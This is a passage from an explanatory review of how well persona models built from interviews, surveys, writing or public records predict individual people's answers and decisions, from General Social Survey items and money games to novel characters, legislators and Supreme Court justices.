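The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on subjects such as government spending, religion and race. Public results from 2022 were available for 132 of the questions. On a typical question, about 7 percent of the 2022 answers would have to change to match the distribution of the participants' answers. For the best prompted models, which were given interviews and surveys, almost 11 percent of the predicted answers would have to change, so the 2022 survey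 described the group better. But the models were better at predicting individual answers. They matched 71.8 percent of them, while guessing the 2022 survey's most common answer for everyone matched only 56.3 percent.

A model can also nearly match a group statistic just because its answers are noisy. Some models received only a paragraph that each participant had written about themselves. The correlations between these models' answers to different questions averaged 0.18, closer to the human average of 0.12 than those of any other prompted model. But these models were also the least accurate about individuals, and their correlations were low because noise in their answers weakened them.

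If a hospital showed that a model reproduced the share of stroke patients who accept an operation, the family of the woman who had the stroke would learn almost nothing about whether it could predict her choice. Testing that requires comparing each person's predicted answers with their actual answers, as both large studies did.

### What interviews and surveys add

Park and colleagues took their interview questions from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States, so that they could not tailor the interview to the test. An AI interviewer asked participants for the story of their lives, then asked about family, work, money, health, politics and religion, adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five games played for money, and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except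 the interview.

Some survey questions nearly repeated a question from the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. The researchers removed 27 such questions and scored the other 150. When a model's input included survey answers, the researchers withheld the ones it had to predict. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.5. The personality column gives the average error in five trait scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

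| What the model received | Survey accuracy (%) | Personality error | Games error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Same guess for everyone* | 59.3 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| *People's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

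The baseline makes the same guess for everyone, using the most common answer on the survey and the average on the other two tests. On the survey, predictions from demographic data scored about one point higher than this baseline. Predictions from interviews and surveys together scored 13.5 points higher than the baseline, closing 67 percent of the 20.2-point gap between it and people's own consistency. The models closed about half of the corresponding gap on the personality test and none of it on the games.

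The well-known figure of 85 percent is a normalized accuracy from the study's 2024 version, and a generic guess also scores high on that measure. The current version uses a stronger base model and reports plain accuracy next to that of the generic guess, so the older figure is mainly of historical interest.

How far these results extend to new situations depends on where the gain came from. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had a language model read each interview and label which survey answers it contained. The interviews stated the answers to 10.5 percent of the questions outright, and stated or implied the answers to 41.4 percent. One person had been "on disability for about 17 years", so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Another described themselves as very liberal on almost everything, which suggests an answer about the death penalty but doesn't guarantee it.

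This overlap varied widely by topic. In their interviews, people had stated or implied 70 percent of their answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26 percent of those about political attitudes and voting and 24 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. Accuracy also improved most on facts and behaviour, from 65 percent with demographic data to 80 percent with an interview. It rose only from 62 to 67 percent on political attitudes and from 61 to 65 percent on social and moral attitudes. Adding the person's other survey answers raised accuracy on these two kinds of attitudes to 71 and 69 percent, respectively.

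Much of the reported gain therefore came from working out facts about people's lives, which is useful but isn't the same as predicting a choice. On questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview models were still 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones.

When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Accuracy was 68.7 percent when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's own way of speaking, so for these questions the content of the interview mattered far more than its wording.

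### Games with real money

The five games are standard tools for studying generosity, trust and cooperation. In one, four players each receive four dollars and decide how much to put into a common pot. The money in the pot doubles and is shared equally, so the group gains from each dollar a player puts in, but that player gets back only fifty cents of it. In another, a player receives three dollars and can send some to a second player, who receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. Participants knew that one randomly chosen game would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars.

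None of the prompted models predicted these choices clearly better than the average choice did. Unlike the survey answers, these choices could rarely be inferred from the interviews. No one said in their interview how they would play, and the labelling model found grounds for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases.

Without information about a game, the models stayed close to what the base model, Opus, did with no personal data. Opus sent half of its money in the trust game and put half into the common pot. With interviews and surveys, the models sent 52 percent and contributed 56 percent on average, while the real participants sent 68 percent and contributed 74 percent. Personal data clearly changed the average only in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate. The base model always cooperated, the models with interviews and surveys cooperated 70 percent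 of the time, and people cooperated 64 percent of the time.

Fine-tuning on other participants' choices reduced the average error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. It had learned how people usually play these games, though its contributions to the common pot were still too high, at 90 percent.

The study shows that a persona model can predict a person's stated attitudes well and still fail to predict that person's actions. It doesn't show that money caused the failure, because the games differed from the survey in topic and format as well as in stakes, and the researchers did not run the same games without money.

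### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers vary something and see how people respond, so a model has to predict a change in behaviour. Park and colleagues used five experiments from published papers. One tested whether people object more to harm when they think it was intentional, and another tested whether people expect to be less bothered by missing a bonus if a coin flip decided it.

The models were fairly good at telling large effects from small ones. With interviews and surveys, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was 0.92, although with only five experiments the uncertainty runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The models were very poor at predicting how large the effects were, and the median overstatement was nearly fivefold. In the coin-flip experiment, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations among people and 2.71 among the models. A researcher who used the simulation to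 plan the experiment on intentional harm would recruit 25 people per group, when the effect among people required 94.

Fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same experiments brought the median ratio down to 1.0, the human value. But the fine-tuned model predicted twice the human effect in the experiment on intentional harm and no effect in the coin-flip experiment. These errors didn't change the median because they fell on opposite sides of it.

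### Nineteen new studies

The second large study started from Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) presented in *Marketing Science*. Its participants spent nearly two and a half hours on personality tests, reasoning tests, economic preferences, classic psychology experiments and a pricing study. In their first test, the resulting models predicted answers to held-out questions with an average accuracy of 72 percent, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. Many of the test questions were well known, so they might have been in the base model's training data.

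Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, some using materials that had never been published. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before seeing the data. They ran between April and June 2025 with 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to interest in a particular job. The base model, GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions with different amounts of information about each person. Accuracy here means the error-based score.

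| What the model received | Accuracy (%) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| *Random answers, no model* | 62.9 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |

Accuracy was close to 75 percent with or without the full record. It was 1.4 points higher with the full record than with a prompt containing no information about the person, and 0.2 points higher than with demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. The full record also improved the correlation, so it helped the models rank people slightly better. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

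A little algebra shows how a model can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. Suppose people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 and the model has the average right. If its predictions have a spread of *s* and a correlation of *r* with the answers, then

average squared error = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

Giving everyone the average answer makes *s* zero, so the error is 1. The model's error is lower than that only if *s* is less than 2*r*, and it is lowest when *s* equals *r*. At a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers. If the predictions varied 60 percent as much, the error would be 1.12. Such a model would capture some real differences between people but exaggerate them so much that predicting the average answer for everyone would be more accurate. Peng and colleagues scored absolute errors,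 so these numbers are only illustrative, but the same trade-off applies.

Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and technology than for political questions or questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, although only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political. Peng and colleagues report that the models leaned towards the acceptable answer on questions such as willingness to be an organ donor. The same bias could affect medical uses, where patients and families often feel that one choice is the respectable one.

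People are poor at guessing where the models will fail. Sixty-eight experts, mostly academics and managers, predicted the results of five experiments. The human result fell within the uncertainty of their average forecast in all five, but the models' result fell outside it in three.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five ways in which their models misrepresented people, based on exploratory analyses they had not committed to in advance. Park and colleagues later ran similar checks on their own models, which used different data and a newer base model. Comparing the two sets of results can show which distortions persist despite those changes.

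**Insufficient individuation.** The answers of Peng and colleagues' models varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were 0.175 of the scale away from the answers of the base model without personal data and 0.252 away from the person's own. In Park and colleagues' study, the models with interviews and surveys did better, matching the person's answers on 73 percent of questions and those of the model without personal data on 64 percent. Low variation is a defect in a simulated population, but it may not be one in a model of one person, because at low correlations, predictions that vary much less than people's answers do better under the formula above.

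**Stereotyping.** The full models' answers were only 0.132 away from those of models given demographic data alone, about half their distance from the real people's answers. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied heavily on demographics. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because human answers contain noise, so even a perfect predictor of a person's stable views would not exactly match the answers they gave that day. Park and colleagues' models with interviews and surveys agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction. Their models with only a self-description agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person.

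**Representation bias**

Peng and colleagues' models were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education and income when the models were given interviews and surveys, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

**Ideological bias.** In the 19 studies, the models' answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also showed less concern about hiring algorithms and online advertising, and less use of Netflix and TikTok. Park and colleagues found almost no political bias towards either side, but most of their models also overstated participants' trust in other people. This kind of bias shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so a correlation can miss it even when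 it makes individual predictions wrong.

**Hyper-rationality.** On factual questions, such as those about fees and surcharges, the models tended to get every answer right, unlike people. They also failed to reproduce two well-known effects in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. People tend to stick with whatever option applies if they do nothing. The models showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in an unpublished one. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the base model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous result.

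Hyper-rationality was the only distortion that personal data did not reduce in Park and colleagues' study, but their measure needs careful interpretation. It is the distance that the models' average choice in each game moves from people's average towards the choice that earns the player most. In the trust game, sending everything would have earned the most, because second players returned an average of 47 percent of the tripled amount. The models sent less than people did, so their choices were both more cautious and less profitable. Most of the measured hyper-rationality comes from the common-pot game, where the models contributed 18 points less than people. These results could be described more simply as the models staying near the base model's tendency to choose fifty-fifty splits.

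A hyper-rational model could get the choice of the woman with the stroke wrong if it predicted that she would weigh the surgeon's one-in-ten figure as a statistician would, when she was thinking of a friend who died on the operating table. Neither study tested a choice like that.

### Why the two studies disagree

Different scoring methods explain part of the difference. In 2024, Park and colleagues' main correlation was across questions for each person, which tends to give higher scores. The current version of their paper includes correlations across people, the kind Peng and colleagues used. For the interview models, these averaged 0.56 on personality traits and 0.67 on six numerical survey questions, but only 0.11 on the money games. Measured this way, Park and colleagues' results are still well above Peng and colleagues' average of 0.20 for surveys and personality, but below it for the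 games.

The difference in base models explains less of the gap between the two teams' results than the models' ages suggest. Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1, but Park and colleagues first ran their study with GPT-4o, which is older still. With GPT-4o, replacing demographic data with interviews and surveys raised survey accuracy from 56.2 to 68.3 percent, a gain of 12.1 points. With Opus 5.5, the gain was 12.4 points. Opus was about 4 points more accurate in all conditions, but personal data helped both models about equally. Changing the base model did not improve predictions in the 19 studies, although neither team reports trying Opus 5.5 on them.

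The most likely main cause is how closely the input was related to the questions. Park and colleagues' survey models predicted some answers to a questionnaire from other answers to it, and by the labelling method described above, those other answers stated or implied 54.8 percent of the missing ones. The 19 studies asked about things like luxury goods and privacy, while the records were mostly personality and reasoning tests.

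The best evidence for this explanation comes from decision-tree classifiers, which both teams trained on the personal records plus other participants' answers to each target question. In Park and colleagues' study, the classifier reached 72.6 percent, almost the same as the best prompted model. In Peng and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on 650 people still had a correlation below 0.29, and the full records made it only slightly more accurate than demographics did. The classifiers had more help than the language models and still struggled, so the records probably contain little about the answers, which would explain part of the language models' errors.

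Other differences may contribute. For half of the 164 outcomes, the wording varied between participants, often because they were in different experimental groups, and correlations were lower for those outcomes. Peng and colleagues also did not retest participants on the new studies. The available figure, 81.7 percent consistency, comes from the same panel on different tasks. If people's answers to the new questions were less stable, the highest correlation any model could reach would be lower too.

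We can only guess how much each factor contributes, because the two studies differ in their participants, records, questions and base models. Collecting both kinds of record from the same people, and asking them both sets of questions, would separate the factors' effects. Outsiders can rerun Peng and colleagues' models, since the data are public. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, for privacy reasons. Three members of their team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, but the team collected the data before the company existed.

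If the explanation is right, the letters may add little to the family's model of the woman. They cover family, money and politics, but the model has to predict a decision about surgery. This is closer to the 19 new studies, where personal data helped little, than to filling in missing answers on a questionnaire.

### Replacing human answers with simulated ones

Many researchers want persona models for a different purpose, to save the cost of asking people. Whether this works depends on what they want to estimate. They can express the value of a simulation as a number of human respondents.

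In the 19 studies, the average of the models' answers to a new question typically differed from the average of people's answers by 0.352σ, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. This is a squared error of about 0.12σ². The average of *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, and Peng and colleagues point out that asking about ten people would do as well as the models. Simulating another thousand people wouldn't help, because the error is a bias that more simulations would repeat.

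The models were more useful for ranking individuals. They matched the correlation achieved by a classifier trained on the answers of about 180 people, and the accuracy it achieved with about 75. This is an advantage for a question nobody has asked yet, although the classifier did better than the models when trained on larger samples.

A safer approach is to combine the two. Suppose a researcher has persona models for a large population and asks a random sample of *n* members the question itself. The combined estimate is

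estimate = *ȳ* + λ(*M* − *m̄*)

where *ȳ* is the average human answer in the sample, *m̄* is the models' average for the same people, *M* is the models' average for the whole population, and λ is a weight. Any constant bias in the models cancels out, because it affects *M* and *m̄* equally. With the best weight and a very large population, the error of the estimate is the same as if the researcher had asked

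*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

people, where *r* is the correlation across people between predictions and answers. At the 0.20 of the 19 studies, 100 human answers become worth about 104. At the 0.56 that Park and colleagues' interview models reached on personality traits, they become worth about 146. Simulated answers can thus stretch a human sample, but only as far as they predict differences between individuals.

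Without a sample of people from the population being studied, researchers have to rely on a correction from elsewhere, which may not transfer. For example, if a model overstates support for a treatment by 8 points among city dwellers, a researcher might subtract 8 points from all its estimates. If the same model understates support by 2 points among rural people, the corrected estimate for them will be 10 points too low instead of 2. The researcher could only discover this error by surveying rural people, because the simulated answers wouldn't reveal it.

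There are good reasons to expect such differences between groups. Park and colleagues checked whether their five experiments affected groups differently, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives. Among people, 2 of 30 comparisons showed a clear difference, about as many as chance would produce. The models with interviews and surveys showed a clear difference in 12, but people showed no clear difference in 11 of those. Both teams worked only with Americans, so a correction based on their data would be untested in other countries.

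## What does imitating someone's writing show about predicting their choices?

The family of the woman who had the stroke has her letters and emails rather than interviews or survey answers. She chose what to write about, and nobody asked her the questions a tester would ask. But a model trained on that much of her writing could sound a lot like her, and her children might trust its prediction about the operation for that reason. Whether they should depends on how strongly sounding like someone is correlated with choosing like them.

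### A model of a philosopher

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tried to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in 2022 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions, about topics such as free will, God and whether robots could have beliefs, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded model answers that were too short, and two more for other reasons, but did not select for quality. Readers saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the model's four and guessed which was his.

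A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. The 98 ordinary participants were right 24 percent of the time, the 302 readers of a philosophy blog 48 percent, and the 25 experts on Dennett's work 51 percent. The researchers had expected the experts to be right at least 80 percent of the time.

This design tests whether readers can tell the texts apart. The model had four chances to fool each reader, and one convincing answer could be enough, but a family that asks its question once might get one of the other three. The experts also rated how much each answer sounded like Dennett on a scale from 1 to 5. His own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's 2.34, so a typical answer from the model was much less convincing than the 51 percent suggests.

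The experiment did not score whether the model reached Dennett's conclusions. On the robot question, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked this answer, while 11 picked one of the model's answers, that some existing robots have beliefs. That view fits some of Dennett's early work, and he later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. The model's answer was thus more recognizable as Dennett's than his own was, but it failed to predict what he would say.

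Other answers were further from Dennett's views. When asked whether animals can suffer, the model once answered that chimpanzees probably can't, and compared treating them well to treating a stone well. Experts rated this answer 1.2 out of 5. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views even when it matched his style, and that readers who don't know his work might not notice.

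All ten questions also dealt with themes from the texts the model had trained on. To find out whether it could reach his conclusions on a new subject, a tester would have to remove everything he wrote about one subject, train the model on the rest, and compare its positions on that subject, rather than its prose, with his.

### Friends and strangers

People who know a writer are harder to fool with an imitation. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues built five persona models from ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer and the models answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions and preferences, and judges ranked the answers by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one model's answers to the real ones. Seven friends ranked the real answers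 first most often.

Even a ranking by people who know the volunteer doesn't show whether a model got the preference right. One question asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to big cities or small ones, and the volunteer answered big cities. One model's reply also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting a quieter life. Another model's reply was that the question was a tough one and both had their appeal. The judges ranked the second reply slightly higher, although it didn't contain a choice. This is a single example with a small difference, but it shows that a chatty, evasive reply can rank above a correct prediction when people are judging how much a reply sounds like the volunteer.

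### From Facebook posts to a personality test

Writing style can't affect the comparison when a model fills in a questionnaire, because the model can only tick boxes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words per person on average. Each model answered a 60-question personality test as each person. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits and compared them with the person's actual scores. The models were GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, all far behind the best models of late 2026.

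The main baseline was a score drawn at random from the distribution in an online sample of more than 130,000 people. The other baselines were the average of that sample, the midpoint of the scale, and the same language models without the posts. On openness, GPT-4 with the posts had an average error of 0.50 when it answered one question at a time, compared with 0.68 for the random draw. But GPT-4 without the posts had an error of only 0.58, and Gemma did slightly better without them (0.47) than with them (0.49).

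A random draw is also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the average for everyone gives a mean error of about 0.80σ, while drawing scores at random gives about 1.13σ because the draws also vary. The openness scores of these 125 people had a standard deviation of 0.62, so guessing the group's average for everyone would give a mean error of about 0.49. GPT-4's estimates were no more accurate than that, even though it was given everyone's posts.

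The average error also hides large differences between people. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Half the group scored 4.25 or more, so a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce this pattern. Di Cursi and colleagues found similar problems with other traits, although the posts helped in a few cases, most clearly with GPT-4 on agreeableness. The models were often weakest for people far from the average, for whom a personal prediction is most useful.

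In another condition, the models received the person's true trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could give answers that matched both high and low scores for extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models mostly drifted back towards typical answers at one end of the scale or the other. Finding the relevant information in someone's writing is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a model can also fail to use information it is given.

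Adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error, which sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed flat. The researchers tested this on only six people's texts with GPT-4 and on one person's texts with all four models, so the evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues saw steady gains as they added up to about eight years of messages, but they measured how many words the model's replies shared with the volunteer's, which reflects wording more than opinions.

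### Positions in new discussions

Taking a side in an argument is closer to making a choice than filling in a personality test is. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the comments of 500 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each model received a user's earlier comments and a new discussion, then predicted which of about six positions the user took. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5 percent, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing.

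The models were much better at listing plausible comments than at identifying which one matched the user's real position. When Gemini 3.7 Flash proposed four possible comments with a probability for each, the user's real position was among them 73 percent of the time. In those cases, the model picked the right one only 35 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether it mattered whose comments the model read. Using a small model, Qwen3-8B, they built a method that weighed each earlier comment as evidence for or against each position. Accuracy was 28.0 percent with the user's own comments and 25.7 percent with somebody else's, a difference that could be due to chance.

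These users had at least been arguing about technology before, whereas the woman's model would have to work from remarks on other subjects. Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, using social media posts about other topics. They found early evidence that such posts can predict a user's stance, but the results varied a lot with the topic, the method and the number of posts. Some posts seemed to help because they contained related keywords, and others because they reflected the user's moral values.

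### Decisions in novels

Few people leave a long record of their lives leading up to a major decision, but novels provide one for their characters. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, cut each text off before the decision, and had models choose between four options. In one example, Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* learns that a court is about to convict another man in his place. He can keep silent, urge the man to flee, look for a legal loophole or give himself up.

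GPT-4 had the highest accuracy of the models, 68 percent, when given a description of the character and relevant passages from the book. Chance was 25 percent. Three students who read the full text of novels they had never heard of got 92 percent, though they covered only six novels between them. In a sample of 40 characters, the model's accuracy was close to chance when it had only the first part of the story and generally rose as it was given more.

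*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested models on smaller decisions, including lines of dialogue, with 17,560 questions from 143 works. The models saw a profile of the character, some earlier behaviour and the current scene, with titles and names removed. The best model picked the character's actual action from four options 86 percent of the time, and did about as well on 28 books that were not in its training data.

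That result is further from solving the problem than it sounds, because a language model wrote the three wrong options to be out of character. A model can therefore score well by ruling out what the character would never do. People facing a hard choice often have several options that are all in character. The woman could accept the operation because she hates depending on others, or refuse it because she has always been careful, and she could have both traits.

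A novel doesn't show what its characters would do in situations outside the book, so testing predictions of those choices requires invented answers. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) placed characters in scenes from the novel, in new situations within its world, and in situations outside that world. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 to 100. Retrieving passages from the novel raised the average score of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by about 7 points on scenes from the book but only by about 2 on situations outside its world. A summary of how the character's values had changed so far raised the score on situations outside its world by 11 points. But the same AI pipeline produced both the summaries and the correct answers, so part of that gain may reflect similarities between them rather than better prediction.

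### Why a novel is easier than a life

A novelist decides both what a character does and what readers learn beforehand. Good novelists prepare readers for turning points and leave out most of what has no bearing on them, which is why more text helped with novels when more Facebook posts didn't. Nobody arranged the woman's letters so that a reader could foresee her decision. Xu and colleagues chose high-quality novels partly because the characters' decisions fit their personalities. Accuracy was highest for science fiction, fantasy and romance, where characters often follow familiar types, so a model can predict some decisions from how such stories usually go.

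A model may also predict a character's choice correctly because it memorized the book. Xu and colleagues replaced names with placeholders. They also excluded very popular novels, because accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews on a Chinese review site. Below that number, accuracy was about the same as for books too new to be in the training data. Gao and colleagues found that adding titles and names raised the accuracy of every model they tested. A private person's decisions are not in any model's training data, so some of a model's accuracy on famous characters won't carry over to predicting that person's choices.

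### Fine-tuning or text in the input

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval of old messages produces a closer resemblance than either method alone. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly captured the volunteer's tone, while retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences. Judges preferred the combination to retrieval alone in 69 percent of comparisons and to fine-tuning alone in 61 percent.

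Fine-tuning a model on someone's writing can make it worse at predicting their positions. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on users' real comments and the positions those users took, it became much better at predicting the wording of new comments. But its accuracy at predicting positions fell from 27.8 to 19.5 percent, partly because it more often failed to name any of the listed positions.

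Whether training improves a model's predictions of choices depends on what the training rewards. Gao and colleagues trained models to prefer a character's real action to an out-of-character one, and accuracy rose by about 9 points. By contrast, CoSER-8B, an existing role-play model, scored 57 percent on their test, while a general Llama model of the same size scored 69 percent. Both teams trained on many people or characters at once. None of these studies fine-tuned a separate model on each person and then tested it on that person's decisions.

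Including all the available text in the input may not be the best alternative. When predicting characters' decisions in novels, Claude 3.5 scored 64.8 percent with the whole preceding text and 67.1 percent with a description and selected passages. The difference is small, and current models handle long texts better.

Fine-tuning the model on the woman's letters could make its answer more persuasive to her family without making it more accurate. The family would do better to reduce the model's predictions to a plain yes or no before judging them.

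### What a written record leaves out

People often keep the reasons for their decisions to themselves, but novelists can tell us what a character is thinking, and the records that Gao and colleagues extracted include those thoughts. Motives matter a great deal for prediction. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 the character's motive, its accuracy rose from 68 to 97 percent. Some of that increase is leakage, since the motive supplied in the Valjean example includes his decision to turn himself in. The woman may have refused a treatment years ago because of a fear she never mentioned to anyone, and no model could learn of that fear from her letters.

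People are more likely to write about some decisions than others. Suppose the woman faced 40 risky choices in her life and took the risk in 20 of them. Taking a risk makes a better story, so she wrote about 15 of those 20 choices and only 5 of the ones where she declined. In her letters she takes the risk 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50. A model based on the letters would overestimate how often she takes risks. More letters of the same kind would not correct this, and testing the model on letters withheld from it would not reveal the error, because those letters would have the same bias.

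The Hacker News test has this limitation too. It covers only discussions that users chose to join, so it cannot show what they think about subjects they don't comment on.

People also write for particular readers. The woman may have played down her illnesses in letters to her children and been franker with her sister, and posts on Facebook or Hacker News are public. Officials also have an audience in mind, but central bankers and legislators leave votes that can be compared with their words. Medicine usually has no such check, and researchers disagree about whether digital footprints reveal what treatment a patient would want. The woman's relatives may remember decisions she made but never wrote about, and these would test a model of her better than another withheld letter.

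## Do models built from officials' records predict their later decisions?

Public officials leave the kind of record that the woman's family lacks. They state their views in public and then make dated decisions under their own names, so a tester can give a persona model the record up to a given day and ask what the official did next. Unlike survey answers, these decisions have real consequences. US Supreme Court justices also explain many of their decisions in writing. According to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*, the Court decided 57 argued cases by written opinion that term, and Justice Thomas alone wrote 26 opinions.

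But officials are easier to predict than the woman. An interest-rate committee answers nearly the same question eight times a year, while she faces this operation once. Law, party and colleagues also limit what officials can do, so a model may predict them well from those limits alone. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical model, by Guimera and Sales-Pardo, that got 83 percent of individual Supreme Court votes right using only the other eight justices' votes and the Court's voting history. Those eight votes aren't known before a ruling, so this wasn't a forecast, but it shows that a justice's vote can often be inferred from colleagues' votes and past voting.

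A tester therefore needs baselines based on the job rather than the person, such as the party line, the most common outcome, or a repeat of the last decision. These serve the same purpose as the item mean in surveys.

### Legislators and the party line

Helm and colleagues used their models of members of Congress to predict votes on 13 bills. For each bill, they had ChatGPT write 20 questions, and each member's model answered every question 20 times as a Tweet, with one of the member's earlier Tweets as a guide. They converted the answers into numbers and measured how similar the models' answers were. To predict one member's vote, they looked up how the members whose models gave the most similar answers had voted on the same bill.

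The median accuracy was 87 percent when Helm and colleagues compared the generated answers and 62 percent when they compared the retrieved Tweets themselves. They conclude that the base model turned Tweets with little relevant information into answers with more. But the prompt also gave the member's name, so the base model may have used what it already knew about the member's party and politics. The experiment doesn't separate that knowledge from what the Tweets added.

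On some bills, such as the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, a flagship Democratic bill, the method did worse than assuming that everyone votes with their party. The method did better than that assumption on bills where many members voted against their party, which are the bills where we can learn something about individuals from their votes.

Suppose 190 of a party's 200 members vote with the party. Predicting that every member will do so is correct 95 percent of the time but identifies none of the ten rebels. A persona model that flags 20 members as likely rebels, eight of them correctly, misclassifies 12 loyal members and two rebels, so its accuracy is 93 percent. But the model is more useful for deciding which members to call before the vote.

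Helm and colleagues built a "flip score" to predict which senators will cross party lines on a bill after the House has voted on it. The score measures how close a senator's generated answers are to those of the nearest House member of the same party who crossed. Across four bills, senators with higher scores crossed more often. The method needs some real votes on a bill before it can predict the others, so it couldn't have forecast the House vote.

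*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested whether models could predict how members voted on proposals. Each model received a member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It also received group representatives' speeches about the proposal, with names and parties removed, and had to predict whether the member voted for, voted against or abstained. Across 27,770 votes, the best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each kind of vote. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, because 77 percent of the real votes were in favour.

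Most of that improvement seems to come from knowing a member's national party, which was the most useful fact in the list. Replacing the list with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article lowered the best model's score slightly, to 0.779. For the centre-left groups, the model usually got the group's position right, so its mistakes were mostly about members who voted against their group. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) found a similar weakness in a Swiss model, which handled differences among the Social Democrats less well than differences within other parties.

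### Supreme Court justices

Justices have no party leaders to follow. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict their decisions from their legal philosophy alone. They picked 110 cases with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, which gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no legal question. The models had to predict both answers.

First, the language model read each justice's earlier opinions and scored them on 14 questions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. A leaning to one side counted as −1 and to the other as +1, and the average of these scores became the justice's profile. The model then received the facts of a new case, the legal question and the profile, but not the justice's name or which side the justice had been on.

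Without a profile, the input is the same for both justices in a case, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Accuracy is then 50 percent by design. With the profile, ten models averaged 61.7 percent, and the best one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2 percent. Because the justices come in opposed pairs,

accuracy = 50% + ½(*R* − *W*)

where *R* is the share of cases in which a model got both justices right and *W* the share in which it got both wrong. An average of 61.7 percent means that *R* was about 23 points larger than *W*.

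The average also hides a large gap between the Court's opinions, where the models were right 82.9 percent of the time, and the dissents, where they were right only 40.6 percent of the time. A coin flip would have got 50 percent of each. The gap arose because the models tended to give the answer the Court had actually given. Without any profile, they gave that answer in 90.9 percent of cases, although always choosing the more common of yes and no would have matched the Court in only 57.3 percent. Zheng and colleagues describe this as recall. A model might also reach the Court's answer by good legal reasoning, but the justices themselves disagreed on these cases, so 90.9 percent is hard to explain that way.

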